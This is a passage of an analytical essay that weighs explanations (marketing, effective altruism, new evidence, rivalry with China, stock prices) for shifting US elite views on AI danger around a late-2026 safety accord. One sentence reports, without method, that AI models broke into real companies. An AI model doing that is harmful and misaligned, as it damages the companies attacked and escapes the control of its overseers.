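Huang's and Zuckerberg's companies also signed, but nobody seems to have concluded that either man had become afraid of AI. The same caution about inferring beliefs from actions should apply to Trump, and to Altman and Musk when they agree to rules.

The administration's next actions will be better evidence of its intentions. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies have until December 31 to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards are due a month later. If officials enforce these dates against a company that misses them, it will be harder to call the accord a gesture. Even then, they might be acting out of concern about hackers or voters rather than fear of extinction.

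### Which explanations survive

The claim that the warnings were marketing doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his shares, or the 1,100 employees who asked for a slower pace in July, and it fits Amodei's fear poorly. It could still be true of Altman and Musk, since September's events reveal little about either of them, though Altman did postpone a share sale that warnings are supposed to help.

Effective altruism still helps explain why some people at the laboratories were worried in the first place. Scribner cites Time's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. But those ties existed long before September, so they can't explain why the alarm spread then, and they certainly can't explain Ted Cruz's position.

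New evidence does explain much of the timing. Models broke into real companies, AI improved quickly, and people who worked with it every day asked for a slower pace. But Huang and Sacks could read about the same incidents, so people must have interpreted the evidence differently depending on what they already thought. Coxon's critics may be right that he was inclined to see danger, but they would then have to allow that Sacks, with his theory of a plot and his hundreds of investments, was inclined not to see it.

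On the other side, the race with China is a well-documented reason for opposing a slowdown, but it explains dismissing the danger much less well, because Amodei worries about China too. The administration's quarrels with Anthropic and its dislike of the company's politics help explain why officials attacked Amodei and effective altruism in particular. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", which sounds more like a complaint about Anthropic's refusal to lift its safeguards than an opinion about superintelligence.

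The stock market explanation is still only an allegation. It would be much stronger if someone found that officials had discussed share prices before Trump's call, or had privately taken the danger seriously while he was calling it a hoax.
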